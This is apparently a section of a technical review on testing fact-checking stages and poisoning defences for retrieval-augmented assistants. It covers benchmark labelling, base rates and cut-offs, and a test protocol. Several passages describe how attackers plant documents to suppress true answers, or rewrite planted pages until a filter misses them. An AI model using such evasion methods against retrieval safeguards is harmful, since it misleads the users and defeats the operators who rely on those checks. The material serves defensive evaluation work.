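Even without an attacker, checkers can be much less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore and found that, where both annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore treats a true claim as it would a false one if its search finds no support for it.

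*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for GPT-5.4 mini on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. At one cut-off, the model recognised 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. A system that blocked every claim the model flagged would have blocked nearly half of the true or mostly true ones. A different cut-off raised the share of true or mostly true claims recognised to 66% and lowered the share of false or mostly false ones to 91%.

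An adversary can make this worse by planting evidence against a true claim. Some of the contaminated evidence in the study by Qazi and colleagues pushed true claims towards the label "false". If an attacker plants a page that gives 6 weeks of leave, a staff assistant's generator might still correctly answer "16 weeks", but a strict stage that counts contradictions may block the answer because the planted page contradicts it. The attacker has then kept the information from employees without getting anyone to believe a false figure.

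Suppressing an answer may be easier than planting one, because a false answer has to pass every check, while a true answer is withheld if any check rejects one of its claims. Adding more checks therefore makes planting harder but suppression easier. Suppression is also less visible, because a refusal looks like ordinary caution. An attacker could use it to hide a drug's side effects or a company's safety record.

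The most direct remedy is to report a conflict between sources instead of treating it as proof that the answer is wrong. The assistant could reply that the approved handbook gives 16 weeks and an unverified page gives 6. The stage would block an answer automatically only if an approved source contradicted it or if a mistake would be dangerous. This rule fails if the attacker can edit the approved source, which would be a more serious problem for the organisation than false alarms.

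Operators should also count refusals by topic. If the assistant normally refuses 2% of questions about parental leave and suddenly refuses 30%, they should check the pages that led to the refusals. The overall refusal rate could hide this jump, since questions about leave may be a small share of all questions.

### Explanations that help users and attackers

A published explanation helps a user spot a wrong verdict. An employee who learns that the assistant rejected "16 weeks" because of an unfamiliar page can report the page, which they couldn't do if they got only a refusal. Explanations also help reviewers. Unlike a single score, each flag from Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline names the missing fact, which a reviewer can look up in the transcript. On ten clinical notes where the pipeline disagreed with their best single-prompt judge, a physician on the research team sided with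 the pipeline every time.

The survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues lists attacks that use a detector's explanations or a fact-checker's feedback to rewrite false text until it passes. Hiding this information gives limited protection, because the attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded without access to the target system's explanations. Even a pass or refusal gives an attacker some feedback.

Explanations can also mislead users, because a checker that has accepted a planted page can use it to write a fluent justification for the wrong verdict. A link to the source, with its owner and date, is more useful than a paragraph of reasoning because the user can judge the source independently.

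Publishing the evidence behind a verdict probably helps users more than attackers. Exact scores, cut-offs and the names of the filters that an answer triggered mean little to most readers, but an attacker can use them to see how close an attempt came. A developer can keep those details in a log for reviewers and limit how often one account can submit slightly altered versions of the same text. An internal assistant can reveal more than a public fact-checking service, where anyone can test attacks against the check.

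## How should a checking stage be tested?

Developers should test a checking stage on errors language models make without being asked to, and against an attacker who knows how the stage works. Many published tests use easier material, such as errors a model wrote on request or attacks designed before the defence existed. A stage can do very well on those tests and still fail in a product.

### How people labelled RAGTruth

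RAGTruth is the source of many figures in earlier sections. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave each of six language models the same 2,965 tasks, about a third of which asked for a description of a restaurant or bar. Two people independently marked the unsupported parts of every answer, and the answer went to a third review if they differed considerably. They used four labels, shown here with examples from the leave policy:

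- Evident conflict: the handbook gives 16 weeks and the answer gives 20.
- Subtle conflict: under the handbook employees may ask for extra leave, but in the answer they have a right to it.
- Evident baseless information: the answer adds a childcare bonus that appears nowhere in the handbook.
- Subtle baseless information: the answer calls the policy generous.

These labels measure whether an answer is grounded. A true detail that the source lacks still counts as an error, but it carries an extra tag so that other researchers can exclude it.

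The two annotators agreed on whether there was an error in 91.8% of answers, and on 78.8% of the marked passages. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are complete, since two people can overlook the same error. Yu and colleagues report that when another team relabelled 408 of the answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Such a large rise suggests that the second team applied a stricter standard as well as finding missed errors. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the wider test set and found 1.68 times as many cases. Under the original labels, correctly flagging an unmarked error would have counted as a false alarm.

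The newer labels also have a weakness. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge every answer, then reviewed by hand the 1,546 where it disagreed with the original label. Apart from a spot check of 70 answers, they did not review those where the model and the label agreed, so errors that both the model and the first annotators missed are still unmarked. The procedure may also favour checkers that use similar language models, including Yu and colleagues' own.

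### Errors written on request

Labelling is expensive, so some benchmarks get their errors by telling a model to write wrong answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers in HaluEval, for example. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares HaluEval with benchmarks of natural errors, including a new one called TRIVIA+. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 samples, with answers from three models and reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. Even after training, each annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes for each sentence.

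The table gives their results for a small model they fine-tuned on each benchmark and for a language-model judge with no special training. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Checker | Measure | HaluEval (written on request) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
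| | Recall | 99% | 70% | 77% |
| | False-alarm rate | 0.1% | about 9% | about 30% |
| Language-model judge | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| | Recall | 87% | 86% | 82% |
| | False-alarm rate | 24% | about 20% | about 29% |

Both checkers have a much higher F1 on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but for different reasons. The fine-tuned model is worse at detecting natural errors, probably because it learned to recognise the style GPT-3.5 uses when asked for a false answer. The judge is about equally good on both datasets, but its F1 is lower on RAGTruth because F1 depends on the share of bad answers, which is about 18% in this RAGTruth test and 50% in HaluEval.

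Every checker did worse on long reference texts. F1 on TRIVIA+ was lower for texts over 5,000 characters than for texts under 1,000, by 0.09 for the judge and by up to 0.23 for the others. Some of this drop could again come from a different share of bad answers between the two groups. But 5,000 characters is only a few pages of a handbook, so a staff assistant that retrieves ten pages would often exceed it.

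### Scores that depend on the dataset

A benchmark can also contain a shortcut that lets a detector score well without checking the answer. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that use the generator's internal states. On RAGTruth answers from a Llama 2 model, the best of these detectors, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of about 0.73 to 0.75. A rule that ignores the answer and flags every description of a restaurant or bar, and nothing else, had an AUROC of 0.71.

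This rule works because 86% of Llama's descriptions contained an error, compared with about half of its other answers. Bad answers are therefore more likely than good ones to be descriptions. Within each kind of task, where the rule is useless, one version of ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

The detectors did no better on new data. When the researchers tuned them on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Rathmayr and colleagues' Grounding Probe transferred to HaluEval's questions, but a model wrote HaluEval's errors on request and such errors are easy to detect, so that result is weaker evidence than it seems.

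Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with naive rules of this kind and with simple probes, and tuning it on one dataset before testing it on another.

### Good rankings with a bad cut-off

AUROC measures only how well a checker ranks items, but a product has to use a cut-off. Suppose a filter gives honest pages suspicion scores below 0.2 and planted pages scores around 0.95, and removes everything above 0.5. An attacker then rewrites the planted pages so that they score between 0.3 and 0.4. The AUROC is still a perfect 1, because every planted page scores higher than every honest one, but the filter no longer removes any planted pages.

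Kumar and Sahaym saw nearly this happen to their own filter. At the cut-off it was using, the filter missed no planted medical pages before they were padded. With the same padding that defeated TrustRAG's first stage, it missed 98.6% of them, although its AUROC was still 0.953. Moving the cut-off so that the filter wrongly removed 5% of legitimate pages reduced the misses to 32.1%. An operator could also move the cut-off, but only after noticing the failure and finding examples of the new pages.

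In one survey of 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents, 12 give no false-alarm rate at the cut-off used. Without this rate, a reader cannot tell whether a filter identified the planted pages or just removed a lot of pages.

### One checker at two base rates

The share of bad answers, or base rate, varies widely between tests. In *RAGBench* (2024), a collection of datasets for RAG systems, it is about 1% for questions on contracts and financial reports and 16% for questions on Covid-19. In RAGTruth, it is 29.1% across all six generators but only 4.9% (48 of 989 questions) for GPT-4.

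The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers at each of these rates, using the language-model judge from Chen and colleagues' test, which had a recall of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

| | All six models (29.1% bad) | GPT-4 alone (4.9% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 291 | 49 |
| Bad answers flagged | 250 | 42 |
| Good answers flagged | 142 | 190 |
| Precision | 64% | 18% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

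The same checker's flags are mostly right with the weaker generators, but more than four in five are wrong with GPT-4. The checker's recall might also be lower in practice, since a better model's errors may be harder to spot. Published precision figures, such as the 40% in the repair study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, apply only to generators that make errors about as often as those tested. Recall and the false-alarm rate are safer to apply to other generators, and a developer who knows both can calculate the precision for any base rate of errors.

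Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. If 15 of 100 samples are poisoned, as in the tests by Giri and colleagues, a rule that accepts every sample scores 85% but catches none of the poisoned ones. A checker that catches 9 of the 15 poisoned samples and wrongly flags 9 of the 85 clean ones also scores 85%.

### Attack success and usefulness

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) report the shares of correct answers, attacker's answers and abstentions together, because a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. They tested 432 versions of a RAG pipeline. Switching from a Llama 4 model to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, lowered abstentions by about 8 percentage points and raised attack success by about 17. Among combinations of components, the pairing of dataset and search method affected attack success most, so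 results from one pipeline don't reliably predict results from another.

A defence can lower a system's accuracy, as a failed attack in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows. The attack, called Phantom, is designed to make a system refuse questions that contain a trigger phrase. It had no effect on the undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG. With RobustRAG, the recorded attack success rate also rose from 0% to 14%, probably because the defence itself caused refusals that the benchmark counted as successful attacks.

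Testers also need to run the defence when nobody is attacking. Most questions in a real product will involve no planted page, so even a low false-alarm rate can affect more people than the attacks do. A setting that looks good under attack can also be useless otherwise. Karunanidhi's memory system, for example, kept out most planted memories but could answer almost nothing if the true memories came from untrusted sources.

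Dahal and Xiong run each question with and without planted pages, and in each case with and without the defence. With one planted page per question, TrustRAG added the false answer to as many responses as it removed it from. Without planted pages, it increased the share of responses containing the false answer by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 21), though some of those responses may have mentioned the answer only to reject it. Testing only with planted pages would have missed this increase.

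It is still unclear whether TrustRAG preserved useful answers. Dahal and Xiong used a language model to grade answers to 200 further questions on clean documents. The grading was inconclusive for 147 answers with TrustRAG and 80 without the defence.

Yingyan He's thesis recommends publishing the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean documents alongside every attack success rate. It also recommends testing layered defences in every combination, because testing one layer at a time cannot show how the layers affect each other.

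### An attacker who adapts

A fixed set of attacks shows only whether a defence stops text that wasn't written to get past it. Real attackers can change their text after a failure, and sometimes a trivial change is enough. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) and *TRIS* (2026) each test a three-layer defence. In *TriShieldRAG*, the adapting attacker makes only two changes, removing the target question from the start of the planted page and giving the page an ordinary title. *TRIS* uses paraphrased questions and five differently worded versions of the false claim. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, both studies found that a filter collapsed once the planted pages no longer contained the exact question.

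Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against attackers who knew about it. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the planted pages used synonyms and 8% when they used paraphrases. This is encouraging, but swapping in synonyms is a fixed method, and an attacker who kept rewriting the pages that failed might do better. When Kumar and Sahaym designed an attack around their own filter, 97.7% of the planted pages got past it.

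A fair test has to give the attacker realistic knowledge. Kumar and Sahaym assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its cut-offs, can add pages from sources they control, and can query the system to find out whether a page reached the generator. They also assume that the attacker cannot change the model or the search component.

When an attacker changes a planted page to get past the filter, the page must still contain the false claim and the search must still return it, or the attack has failed. Testers should also check that an attack evades the defence before calling it adaptive. *TriShieldRAG* does this by scoring every planted page with its first filter and stopping the test unless all the pages pass. *TRIS* adds a worst case in which the planted pages always appear at the top of the prompt, so the defence can't look good just because the search missed them.

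Even then, the result is only a lower bound on what attackers can do. If one team fails to break a defence within a fixed number of attempts, that is some evidence that the defence is strong, but a better-funded team might succeed.

### Judging one checker with another

Many tests use labels from a language model because human labeling is slow and expensive. This is risky when the checker being tested is also a language model, since both may make the same mistakes, which the test would then score as correct.

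Chen and colleagues used TRIVIA+ to measure how checkers' scores change when a language model labels the test answers instead of people. The model's labels were right 74.9% of the time. A checker that used the standard judge prompt plus three examples had an F1 of 0.929 on the model's labels but 0.692 on the human labels. The fine-tuned checker, which resembled the labelling model less, scored only 0.045 higher on the model's labels than on the human ones. The model's labels also widened the three-example checker's lead over a version of SelfCheckGPT, from less than 0.02 on the human labels to nearly 0.17.

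Published benchmarks have this problem to different degrees. GPT-4 produced the labels in *RAGBench*. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, added answers from newer models to RAGTruth and used another model to label them. The researchers inspected a sample and found that the labeling model rarely missed a clear error but often flagged text that was fine. A checker that makes the same mistakes would score higher on those labels than it should.

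A human audit can show how far to trust a judge. Dahal and Xiong compared their judge's verdicts with human ones on whether each of 95 responses endorsed the attacker's answer. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 responses and matched the human verdict on 64 of them. It gave no definite verdict on the other 26, so leaving those out would overstate its usefulness.

Yingyan He suggests adding a second scorer from another model family and finalizing its prompt before it judges any answers. That should help, but different models tend to share mistakes, so people still need to label a random sample, including answers the models agree on.

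### A test protocol

For the staff assistant, a reasonable test would have these parts:

1. Natural errors. Use employees' real questions and the generator that the product will use, and have people label the answers. If 2% of answers are bad, finding 100 bad ones at random means labelling about 5,000. It is cheaper to label every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest, then scale up the sample to estimate how many errors the checker missed.
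2. New domains. Choose the cut-off on questions about leave and pay, fix it, and then test on expenses and IT, with some long documents. Include a naive rule for comparison. Inputs that the checker cannot process should count as failures, because ReDeEP could not handle 14% to 22% of the responses in TRIVIA+.
3. Clean and poisoned collections. Run every question in Dahal and Xiong's four conditions. Include some genuine policy changes as well, so that a defence loses marks if it blocks the page that raises parental leave to 18 weeks.
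4. An adapting attacker. Give the code and cut-offs to someone who did not build the defence, allow a fixed number of attempts, and report how success grows with that number.
5. End-to-end error. After any rewriting or blocking, count how many questions ended in a correct answer, a false answer or a refusal.
6. False alarms. On clean data, report the share of good answers that the stage changed or blocked. If it also filters documents, report the share of honest documents that it removed, as *GuardRAG* does.
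7. Delay. Measure it on the hardware that the product will use, and include the slowest few per cent of questions as well as the average. On an ordinary desktop processor, two of the filters that Kumar and Sahaym tested added about half a second to every question.
8. Confidence intervals. If an attack succeeds on 0 of 100 questions, the 95% interval still reaches 3.7%, and getting it below 1% takes about 380 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If several questions share the same planted pages, as in Dahal and Xiong's test, the tester should treat each group as a unit, which usually makes the interval wider.
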